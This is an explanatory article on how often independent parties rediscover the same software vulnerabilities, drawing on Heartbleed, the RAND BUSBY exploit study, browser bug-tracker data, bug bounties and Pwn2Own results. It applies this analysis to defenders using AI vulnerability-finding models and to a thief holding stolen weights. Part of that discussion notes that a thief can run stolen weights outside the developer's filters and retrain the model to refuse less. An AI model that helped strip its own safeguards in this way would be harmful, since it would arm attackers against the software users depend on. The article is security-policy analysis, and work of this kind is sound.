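# Vulnerability rediscovery rates and whether defenders' AI finds the same bugs as a stolen copy of the model

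## What it means to find the same vulnerability twice

Vulnerability rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds a software flaw that a first party already knows about. Researchers have tried to measure it since at least 2005, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). Early studies addressed a dispute over whether hunting for flaws does any lasting good, and later ones were meant to help governments decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report. The question now also applies to AI models, because defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, and someone with a stolen copy can search the same software for flaws to attack.

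### One bug, from discovery to repair

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, illustrates most of the terms. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short text to send back, along with the text's length. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker who sent one byte and stated a length of 64,000 got back roughly 64,000 bytes, nearly all of them from the server's memory next to the text, sometimes including passwords and private keys.

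A vulnerability, which security writers often call a bug, is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security rule, here the rule that strangers may not read a server's memory. The oversized request is an exploit, meaning code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix, and Heartbleed was one until 7 April 2014, when OpenSSL released a patch that added the missing check. Heartbleed's catalogue number, CVE-2014-0160, comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which numbers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that people can tell which one others mean.

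Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL's code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's own list credits only Mehta, as Herr and colleagues point out, so a count based on that list would miss even this well-known rediscovery.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, describes the usual path of a bug. The finder picks a target, discovers a flaw, proves that it can be triggered and reports it to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code. The maintainer triages the report (checks it and decides how urgent it is), then writes, tests and releases a patch. Whoever runs the software then has to install the patch.

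The finder customarily keeps the details private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, while the maintainer works on a fix. This custom is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the bug in the meantime. If rediscovery is common, the same 90 days also give a second finder time to attack. An attacker may still be able to use the bug after the fix is released, because organisations take time to install it. Lbath and colleagues note that large organisations sometimes need over half a year to get a client-software fix onto 90% of their computers. The time between a fix becoming public and its installation is called the patch gap.

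### When two finds count as one bug

Two searchers rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so anyone comparing their lists needs a rule for matching entries. Two entries might count as the same vulnerability if they share a symptom, a faulty line of code, or a root cause, or if one fix resolves both.

These can give different answers even for a single crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug that a language model from the AI company Anthropic found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's networking code checked the end of an acknowledged range of data but not its start, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code could write through a null pointer, but only if one number was both below one limit and above another, which looks impossible. An attacker could choose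 a start position so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, making both comparisons true and crashing the machine.

One searcher might report the missing check and another the bad write. They have found two bugs if we count by faulty line, but one if we count by symptom. Adding the missing check would stop the attack whichever line they reported. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also treat interdependent conditions as a single vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow that occurs only after an integer overflow.

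Matching by symptom can also count two flaws as one. Two unrelated mistakes can crash the same server, and fixing one leaves the other open. The CVE Program therefore assigns separate numbers mainly when flaws are "independently fixable". If the person assigning the numbers is unsure whether they are, the flaws share one. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code also share a number, but if it is unclear whether they do, they get separate ones. A count of CVE numbers can therefore be too low because of the first kind of doubt or too high because of the second.

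The choice of counting rule can completely change a result. Until the mid-2010s, several flaws of the same type in the same version of a product received a single CVE number. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a person who publishes five such flaws within 24 hours and gets one number for all of them. It proposes counting flaws separately if they can be fixed independently.

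Suppose that five functions in a program each lack a length check, that Alice reports functions 1, 2 and 3, and that Bob reports 3, 4 and 5. Under the old rule there is one vulnerability and both found it, an overlap of 100%. Under the newer rule there are five, and Alice found one of Bob's three, an overlap of 33%. Once the vendor has repaired what Alice reported, Bob can still get in through functions 4 and 5, so the second figure describes his position and the first is badly misleading. (A careful maintainer might read Alice's report, look for the same mistake elsewhere and repair all five. Fixes sometimes reach further than finds.)

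Tests of AI models tend to use stricter rules still. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models could rediscover 95 published vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE's AI tool had found first. A finding counted only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and security impact. Naming the right file or type of flaw was not enough, and the judge, itself a language model, kept partial matches out of the main score. This is a sensible way to stop a scanner from scoring with vague guesses, but it is probably a little too strict for comparing a thief's finds with a defender's. A report that identifies the right missing check but the wrong consequence would not match, even though adding the check would fix the vulnerability.

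For an attacker, the deciding factor is whether the fix for the defender's find also stops the attacker's exploit. It may not, even if both found exactly the same vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, the remaining flaw may get a new number or keep the old one, but it is still open to attack either way.

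The two finds must also be independent. Herr and colleagues rechecked their data and found that many "duplicates" in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from a single automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug repeatedly. For Firefox, they kept only high- or critical-severity duplicates from different reporters, and they also extended the dataset. The rediscovery rate fell from 17.1% to 14%.

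### Three numbers that look alike

Published rediscovery rates differ several-fold, partly because researchers have measured different things under similar names.

A collision rate is the share of one group's secret zero-days that outsiders find and make public within a given period, such as a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, put the one-year rate at about 5.7% for one private collection. The rate doesn't count outsiders who find a bug and keep it secret. It also means little without its period. Ablon warned in conference slides that the choice of interval can change the percentage significantly.

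A duplicate rate calculated from vendors' records can count either bugs or reports. Herr and colleagues count bugs. If a vendor has ten bugs on file and a second person reports one of them, the rate is 10%. If eleven people in total report that bug, the rate is still 10%, but ten of the vendor's twenty reports are now duplicates, so counting reports would give 50%. Under both methods, duplicates start accumulating after the first report and mostly stop when the fix becomes public, because nobody gains much by reporting a bug that has already been repaired. A project that patches within a week will therefore record few duplicates, however easy its bugs are to find.

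Overlap compares the bugs that two parties have found after each has finished searching the same version of the same program. It doesn't involve waiting or disclosure, but it does depend on whose list is the denominator. Suppose defenders find 200 bugs, a thief finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The thief found 20% of the defenders' bugs, while the defenders found 80% of the thief's. Only the second percentage helps measure what the thief has left to use.

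A low collision rate is not evidence that a defender's model and a stolen copy of it would find few of the same bugs. The rate reflects what outsiders happened to be looking at that year, with whatever tools they had, which is very different from two copies of one model searching the same code.

### How a language model searches code

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. To search code, the model also needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions, files and tools and checks its findings.

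Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness that puts the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and prompts the model, essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if necessary. It ends with either a bug report and a working demonstration or a statement that it found nothing. Many copies work in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they do not all return the same bug. In an earlier step, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and these ratings set the order of the starting files. A final copy of the model receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

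A run is one complete attempt by a model to search a codebase; some papers call it a pass or a scan. Carlini and colleagues appear to use "run" for something smaller, the attempt of a single copy of the model. A thousand such attempts on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the crash bug described above along with several dozen other findings. The attempt that found the crash bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would find it. The token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write, limits how many places it can look and how long it can spend on each.

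Random sampling makes a model's results vary between runs even when everything else is the same. An early random choice may lead one run to the code that handles network packets and another to the login code, after which the two runs have little in common. Simecek and colleagues gave each of ten models four identical passes over the same files, and most of the vulnerabilities a model found turned up in only some of those passes.

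### What a thief would have

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them and has the hardware can run the model without an account, without leaving usage logs with the developer, and without the filters the developer places around its service. The thief can also retrain the model to refuse less. The weights do not include the defenders' harness, list of finds or computing budget, so the thief has to build or buy a harness and pay for the search. Each run also involves new random sampling, so its results can differ from those of the defenders' runs.

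This stopped being hypothetical on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not release the model generally. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave selected defenders first use of the model because it expected others to have similar capabilities soon. By June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a tiered programme that gives vetted security professionals newer models with fewer blocking filters.

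How much such a head start is worth if the weights leak can be put in terms of sets. Let *D* be the bugs that defenders have found in some piece of software, and *F* the part of *D* for which the fix is already installed on the machines at risk. Let *T* be the bugs that the thief's search would find in the same software. The remaining bugs, *R*, are those in *T* but not in *F*:

*R* = *T* \ *F*

The bugs a thief can still use are those the defenders never found and those they found but have not yet fixed everywhere. In the earlier example, the thief finds 50 bugs, of which the defenders also found 40. If fixes for 25 of those 40 are installed, 25 bugs remain: 10 that the defenders missed and 15 that they know about. Better searching shrinks only the first group. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found,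 according to Carlini and colleagues, so a thief who took the weights that day could still have used almost all the bugs they found, however closely the two searches agreed.

Not every bug in *R* is usable in an attack. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn one 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview failed to build one for a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. Another set of runs would also produce a somewhat different *T*, so the size of *R* is an expected value. It depends on how repeatable the model's searches are, how differently the two sides run them, how many bugs the software contains, and how fast fixes reach the machines.

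## How often others find a secret zero-day

Long before AI models could search code, governments had a practical reason to ask how often two parties find the same bug. Intelligence and police agencies use zero-days to break into computers, and any flaw they keep secret stays open to whoever else finds it. The best-known estimate of this collision rate, about 5.7% a year, comes from the RAND study by Ablon and Bogart. The figure is easy to misread, and it comes from an unusual dataset.

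### The decision to keep or disclose a flaw

In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide jointly whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying and police work. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) explains that the government is supposed to disclose a flaw when its interest in a patch outweighs its interest in exploiting it. The public learned of the process only after allegations that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw and kept quiet.

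In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions officials should ask when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. One is how likely someone else is to find it. Others are how widely the vulnerable system is used, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and whether it could exploit the flaw briefly and then disclose it.

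American intelligence officials call a flaw "nobody but us" when they think no adversary can find or use it. Keeping such a flaw secret does the public little harm if they are right, but if they are wrong, it leaves their own citizens open to an attack that a patch would have stopped. In RAND's press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), Ablon said that disclosing a flaw an adversary also holds pushes the vendor to fix it, which stops the adversary from using it. But if the adversary doesn't have the flaw, disclosure lets it protect its own machines while keeping its own stock of flaws secret.

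AI has reopened the debate. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that vendors could use AI to find and patch the bugs that government hackers depend on. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) want to change the VEP because they expect AI to find a very large number of vulnerabilities.

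### BUSBY's exploits

Agencies do not publish their stockpiles, so Ablon and Bogart used the records of a private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, for software from 64 vendors, including 55 exploits for Microsoft products and 39 for Linux. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to share.

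Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and notes. They gave each exploit a birth date, usually the day BUSBY logged the vulnerability as worth exploiting. Its death date was the day an outsider made the vulnerability public, if that had happened. To look for disclosures, the analysts searched the web and vulnerability databases for function names and other telltale details, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability. They counted a vulnerability as public even if someone had only described it on a mailing list as an ordinary error.

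"Known" and "unknown" turned out to be too crude, so Ablon and Bogart sorted the exploits into seven groups:

| Status | Situation in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Living | No public sign of the flaw, in software that the vendor still maintains | 66 |
| Immortal | No public sign of the flaw, in software that the vendor has abandoned | 13 |
| Security patch | An outsider found the flaw, and an advisory or patch followed | 69 |
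| Publicly shared | An outsider described the flaw, but nobody issued an advisory or patch | 6 |
| Killed by BUSBY | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself | 8 |
| Code refactor | Programmers rewrote the code and removed the flaw, apparently without noticing it | 21 |
| Uncertain | The analysts could not tell | 24 |

The three public groups add up to 83 exploits, or 40% of the total. Outsiders were responsible for only 75 of these, or 36% of the total, because BUSBY gave away the other eight.

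### How long the secrets lasted

Averaging only the exploits that had become public would underestimate how long exploits stay secret, because it would leave out those still secret when the study ended. An exploit from 2014 that was still secret in March 2016, which statisticians would call a censored record, might have stayed secret for another month or another decade. Survival analysis includes such records by counting the time each exploit was observed, just as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

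Ablon and Bogart applied this to the 127 exploits that had a birth date and were either living or made public by outsiders. In the first year of life, 26 of the 127 died and five left the count because the study ended before their first birthday. If those five count as present for half the year on average, 26 deaths among 124.5 exploits is a loss of 21%. In the second year, ten of the remaining 96 died and seven left the count, a loss of about 11%. The share surviving two years is the product of the two survival rates:

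(1 − 26/124.5) × (1 − 10/92.5) ≈ 0.79 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71

The study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which makes the same kind of calculation each time an exploit dies, without grouping deaths by year. It estimated that a quarter of exploits were dead by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 years and three quarters by 9.53 years. The last figure is weak because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years, and the death of one of them took the estimated share surviving below 25%.

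The average of 6.9 years needed a further assumption. An average life depends on when the last survivors die, and about half of the 127 had not died. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that a secret exploit is equally likely to become public at any age. The best fit was a hazard of 0.145 deaths per exploit per year, and the average life is one divided by that:

1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9 years

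The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A constant hazard looked reasonable over the whole period, but the authors acknowledge that the curve overstates survival in the first two years. It implies that 13.5% of exploits die in their first year, but 21% did. So 6.9 years is partly a projection for exploits that were still secret, and it is a poor guide to the early months.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for traits an agency could use to tell which flaws were safe to keep. They compared types of vulnerability, operating systems, open and closed source code, and exploits that work remotely with those that need prior access to the machine. None of the differences was statistically significant. With only 63 deaths to divide among so many categories, they could easily have missed a real difference.

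### Where the 5.7% comes from

Ablon and Bogart calculated the collision rate separately. They imagined an organisation that checks its stock of zero-days at regular intervals. During each interval, it adds any it finds. At the end, it works out what share of the stock has become public, discards that share and carries the rest into the next interval. The collision rate is the median of these shares.

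The rate was 5.76% with 365-day intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. The median was zero with intervals of 30 days or one day. Treating all 14 years as one interval gave a rate of 40%.

The numbers differ so much partly because a longer wait gives outsiders more time, and partly because median rates for shorter periods may not add up to the yearly rate. Suppose a stockpile of 100 exploits loses six in a year, three in March and three in October. The yearly rate is 6%, but the median monthly rate is zero because nothing happened in ten of the twelve months, and multiplying it by twelve still gives zero. BUSBY's figures show a smaller gap of the same kind, with four quarters at 0.87% adding up to about 3.5%, well short of the yearly rate of 5.76%.

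The yearly shares also varied widely, from about 1% to about 23% in the study's chart. The highest was in an early year when BUSBY had only about two dozen exploits. The standard deviation, 6.79 percentage points, is larger than the median.

RAND's press release quotes a 5.7% annual collision rate alongside an average exploit life of 6.9 years, but a stockpile that steadily lost 5.76% of its exploits a year would have an average life of about 17 years. The two figures disagree mainly because they count different exploits. The collision rate includes exploits for abandoned software, flaws that programmers had already removed by accident, and flaws of uncertain status. Few of these could ever count as collisions, so they lower the rate. The survival analysis behind the 6.9-year figure excludes them. The rate is also lower because a stockpile contains many older exploits that have already survived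 their risky first year.

The 21% is therefore a better estimate than the 5.7% of the chance that a newly found bug will be public within a year. It may be somewhat too high, since it leaves out flaws that disappeared when code was rewritten. But even if all 80 exploits missing from the survival analysis had lasted a year, the rate would still be 12.6% (26 of 207). Clary gives 5.7% as the risk of independent discovery within one year, which is a natural reading of the report but not what the calculation measures.

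### How far the evidence goes

Some readers drew strong conclusions from the study. Clary thought that the VEP might be working well even if it led to little or no disclosure. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA security researcher, who agreed that the evidence did not support the idea that slow disclosure puts everyone at serious risk. Ablon and Bogart wrote more cautiously that low collision rates could make stockpiling reasonable, but that some people would find any chance of rediscovery too dangerous. On that view, an agency should keep a flaw only if it is confident that nobody else will find it.

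All the exploits came from one supplier. Ablon and Bogart asked others for data and got none. Within BUSBY, three people wrote 92 of the exploits, and one of the three worked only on Linux, so a few individuals' habits could have shaped the results. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold, but said the findings apply only to similar collections. The data probably slightly understate how long the exploits stayed secret, because they leave out 20 to 30 that BUSBY's customers were presumably still using.

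BUSBY also kept only flaws that it could use. Exploit developers interviewed by Ablon and Bogart gave estimates of how many bugs meet that standard that ranged from under 1% to 50%. Some research groups avoid automated tools and read the code by hand, hoping to find flaws that nobody else will. A collection built this way probably has fewer collisions than a random sample of vulnerabilities would. BUSBY's own records provide some support for this. It bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those died, at an average age of about 1.4 years. Ablon and Bogart left those seven out of the survival analysis because the exploits had no birth dates.

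Many exploits, however, chain several flaws together, and Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead if an outsider found any one of them. This has the opposite effect, making exploits die faster than the individual bugs in them.

The most serious limitation is that the collision rate misses flaws found by outsiders who keep quiet, such as a foreign intelligence service. Ablon and Bogart list other reasons for silence. A researcher may be saving a bug for a hacking contest, may owe secrecy to a former employer, or may find the vendor too difficult to deal with. Vendors also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Ablon and Bogart tried to compensate by counting a flaw as dead after even a passing public mention, but this still misses discoveries that nobody mentioned.

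They used public finders as a stand-in for adversaries because they had no data on adversaries, and they call this a weak assumption. The true overlap between two governments could be higher, since both want similar flaws and may look for them in similar ways. It could also be lower, because an attacker who already has a few ways into a product has little reason to look for more. Clary notes Aitel and Matt Tait's argument that there is no clear evidence of overlap between American zero-days and those of Russia or China. This lack of evidence only weakly supports "nobody but us", because all three governments would be unlikely to publish it. The study also leaves out theft, which can give an adversary a secret exploit without rediscovery, as the Shadow Brokers leak of NSA hacking tools showed.

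Public discoveries were also not always independent of one another. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one bug becomes public, many others start searching the same part of the code. They found 24 BUSBY exploits whose flaws were very close to ones that outsiders had published. Thirteen of the 24 were dead, and nine were still secret despite patches to the code around them. BUSBY had found one of its exploits by reading a new advisory and looking for similar mistakes nearby.

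### Why practitioners reported shorter lives

Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. That is much shorter than the 6.9-year figure. Brown also said that the security industry had grown rapidly and that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so.

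The two estimates may not measure the same thing. A seller probably considers an exploit finished when it stops working on the current version of the software, whatever the reason. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because of routine code changes, and that independent rediscovery was less common. The survival analysis excludes exploits that stopped working because of routine code changes. One team preferred its exploits to last only 18 months, so that customers would come back for new ones.

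Brown may also have been right that times had changed. The BUSBY data go back to 2002, when far fewer people were hunting for bugs, and an average over 14 years is a poor guide to the last few. The records are inconclusive. Exploits from 2010 survived less well than those from any other year, but some from 2008 onwards outlived earlier ones, and the authors could not explain why. The data also stop in March 2016, before language models could find such bugs.

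### Two parties with the same model

The 5.7% rate is probably far too low an estimate of how often two parties running the same AI model would find the same bugs, because BUSBY's people and the public finders often used different methods. Ablon and Bogart suggest this is one reason the rate is low, since automated testing and reading code by hand tend to find different bugs.

They also point out that researchers using the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. A defender and a thief running the same model would share many techniques. The study can't give a better estimate of how often they would find the same flaws, because it didn't test identical searchers on the same code, and the people who publicly disclosed flaws worked at human speed.

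The closest evidence in BUSBY's records is two cases in which an analyst found the same vulnerability more than once. In the first, one analyst found the vulnerability behind three exploits, twice within a month and again more than a year later. BUSBY realised that it was the same vulnerability only when a public advisory appeared. In the second, a different analyst found another flaw twice, three years apart, in the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of a system. Five exploits are too few to give a rate, but in both cases someone searching with the same skills and habits found the same bug again without meaning to.

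## Duplicate reports in vendor records, bug bounties and hacking contests

People who find a bug and want it fixed usually tell the vendor, so vendors learn of many rediscoveries that never become public. Vendors rarely publish their full records of duplicate reports, but Microsoft's security bulletins of the early 2000s sometimes thanked two or three people for reporting the same flaw.

### Shared credits at Microsoft

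Ozment counted these credits in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) to test a claim by Eric Rescorla, another security researcher. Rescorla had argued that software contains so many flaws that attackers are unlikely to find the same ones as well-meaning researchers. If so, patches could do more harm than good by revealing flaws that attackers would otherwise have missed.

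Microsoft announced 288 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 and credited someone for 182 of them. Fourteen of the 182 (7.7%) had more than one independent reporter, with two reporters for 12 of them and three for the other two. People who share a credit may have worked together, so Ozment looked for a public report or an email in which a reporter described the find as independent.

The true rate was probably higher. Microsoft could credit a second finder only if they reported the bug before the patch came out, usually less than three months after the first report. In one of the 14 cases, the second report arrived more than two years after the first, and in another, about 15 months after. Both were counted only because Microsoft took unusually long to release the patches, 758 and 546 days.

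Microsoft may also have left some second reporters out of its bulletins. If its own staff and an outsider both found a flaw, the bulletin would probably have credited only the outsider. But Microsoft may also have treated two similar flaws as one, which would make the count of rediscoveries too high. Even so, 14 confirmed cases were enough for Ozment to reject Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore.

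### The records of four projects

Bug trackers, where projects log and discuss reports, contain far more detail than credits do. Herr and colleagues used them to study Firefox, Chrome and Android, but had to rely on credits for OpenSSL. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, plus medium ones for OpenSSL. For the two browsers, they included only flaws in publicly released versions.

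| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

A vulnerability counted as rediscovered if two parties had reported it. In February 2011, for example, a researcher known as SkyLined reported a Chrome flaw, and a Microsoft employee reported the same one 11 days later. Google could be one of the parties. Its staff found a flaw in Chrome's speech-recognition code in January 2015, 19 days before the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported it. ZDI buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, feeds junk data to Chrome until something crashes, and a bug it found also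 counted as rediscovered if an outsider had found it too.

Two thirds of the records come from Chrome, so the overall 12.7% mostly reflects one browser. An earlier study by Matthew Finifter and colleagues put Chrome's rate at only 4.6%. OpenSSL's 3.5% is based on two rediscovered bugs, too few to rule out a rate of 10%. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for a second person to find it.

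The study doesn't explain why Android's rate was so high. One possible reason is better records, since a Google employee matched reports from the company's internal and public trackers. Another may be publicity, since several duplicates involved Stagefright, Android's media-handling code, which became famous in 2015 when researchers showed that a crafted message could take over a phone. People who searched it after that were not working entirely independently.

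Most rediscovered bugs had a single duplicate. About 20% of those in Chrome and about 30% of those in Firefox and Android had more than one, and one bug had 11.

Rediscoveries tended to come early. Chrome's rate was 6.9% one month after the first report and 10.2% after a year, so about two thirds of the year's rediscoveries came in the first month. Only 10 of the 195 came after more than six months. Herr and colleagues' figure for Android, more than 60% within a month, is doubtful because they had Android's dates only by month, and just 20 of its 77 duplicates came in the same month as the original. They also based the 60% on a rate of 13.9%, which they had described in the abstract of their first version as the rate within 60 days.

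### Correcting the Chrome count

That first version, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put the share rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%. It also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered.

A blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), challenged the Chrome data, in which 468 of 3,397 records, or 13.8%, had duplicates. The blogger looked up the 468 records and found that in most cases automated testing had reported the same bug twice. The blogger estimated that about 45 were real rediscoveries, or 1.3% of all records. That rate is probably too low, because the blogger counted only duplicates with a CVE number but divided by all the records, including those without one.

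On 27 July, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) accepted that they had been wrong to rely on the tracker's "duplicate" labels. They also withdrew the claim about government secrets, which came from a thought experiment that applied their rates to an outside estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 bugs. Nobody had publicly described what such bugs are like.

An interim recount in conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave 6.2% for Chrome and 10.1% overall. The October revision raised these to 10.8% and 12.7% after a manual check of the duplicates and the addition of some newly accessible records. Estimates for Chrome ranged from 1.3% to 13.8% within a few months, mostly because people disagreed about which records to count.

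### Bug bounties

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws, but usually only the first valid report of a bug earns money. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models programmes with this rule.

The largest public dataset comes from Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. It covers Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, up to September 2022. Duplicates made up 3,905 of Chromium's 25,358 valid reports (15.4%) and 1,262 of Firefox's 6,066 (20.8%), not counting repeat reports by the same person. The share of bugs that someone rediscovered was lower:

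| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to patch | Bugs rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.4% |

Stable releases go to the public, while development releases go mainly to testers. Chromium's development bugs look harder to rediscover partly because far fewer people were looking for them, and they had 12 days to do so instead of 81. Atefi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often someone rediscovered a still-unpatched bug each week. By that measure, rediscovery was less common in stable releases than in development ones. They concluded that hunters find many of the easy bugs before a version reaches the public.

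The chance of rediscovery also dropped steeply in the first few days after a bug's first report, then levelled off into a long tail. Atefi and colleagues take this as evidence that a limited number of bugs are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. An average rediscovery rate therefore describes neither group well.

The evidence is mixed on whether more severe bugs are rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe bugs, 28.1% for the next level and 25.8% for the one after that. In both browsers, however, people rediscovered critical bugs more often than most other bugs, which may be because higher rewards drew more hunters to them.

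Adding bug hunters increases duplicates faster than it increases finds. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Zrahia and others, which found that valid duplicates rose disproportionately when more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If ten hunters each have a 1% chance of finding a certain bug, they will send an average of 0.1 reports of it, of which 0.0044 will be duplicates. Doubling the number of hunters to 20 doubles the reports to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the duplicates to 0.018.

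Recent changes on the platforms could raise or lower duplicate rates. HackerOne (2026), another bounty platform, reports that the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% from 2024 to 2026. A larger backlog leaves more bugs for other researchers to report again. But the average time customers took to fix critical flaws also fell by 61% in two years, which leaves less time for duplicate reports of those flaws.

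Submissions to HackerOne grew by 76% in a year to a record in March 2026, and about 25% of findings proved exploitable. With so many invalid reports, a duplicate rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of valid reports or of all submissions. If 25 of 100 submissions are valid and five of those are duplicates, the rate is 20% of valid reports and 5% of all submissions.

### Collisions at Pwn2Own

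ZDI also runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into named products on stage for prizes. A random draw decides who goes first, as in the schedule for Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). An attempt is a collision if it uses a bug that another researcher has found or that was already known, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026) by VicOne, the car-security company that co-hosts the automotive contest.

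News reports usually leave collisions out of their totals. For example, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) gives 98 unique zero-days for the Irish contest in October 2026. Calculating a collision rate requires the results of each attempt, which ZDI publishes day by day.

At Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026, 64 attempts succeeded, and ZDI marked 29 of them (45%) as full or partial collisions. The share rose from 8 of 24 on the first day to 14 of 27 on the second and 7 of 13 on the third (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). One would expect a rise, since later contestants have more earlier attempts to collide with.

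The collision rate varied widely between products. Eight of the ten successful attempts on one home car charger, the Grizzl-E Smart 40A, were collisions. The first entrant to break into it had used a password built into the device, which is among the first things an experienced bug hunter would look for. There were no collisions among the four successful attempts on a Sony car stereo or the four on an Alpitronic fast charger.

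The collision rate was lower in Berlin in May 2026, at 10 of 36 successful attempts (28%). *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists three collisions among 16 successes on the first day, four among 12 on the second and three among eight on the third. All three successful attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, were collisions. Five contestants broke into Windows 11 without a collision, which suggests that Windows still had plenty of bugs of the kind they needed.

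These figures overstate how often two contestants found the same bug. In seven of Berlin's ten collisions, someone knew about the bug before the contest, and only three involved a bug from an earlier attempt. Many attempts also chain several bugs together, and ZDI marks the whole attempt as a collision if even one of them was known. If each bug had an independent 20% chance of being known, a chain of three would collide 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

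### Why people find the same bugs

Ozment suggested several reasons for rediscovery. People use similar tools to find flaws, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. Once someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for it in every popular product. Researchers also focus on the same type of program when it becomes a fashionable target. Between August and October 2004, they published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. Finally, a newly released product still contains all its obvious flaws, and many people start using it at once.

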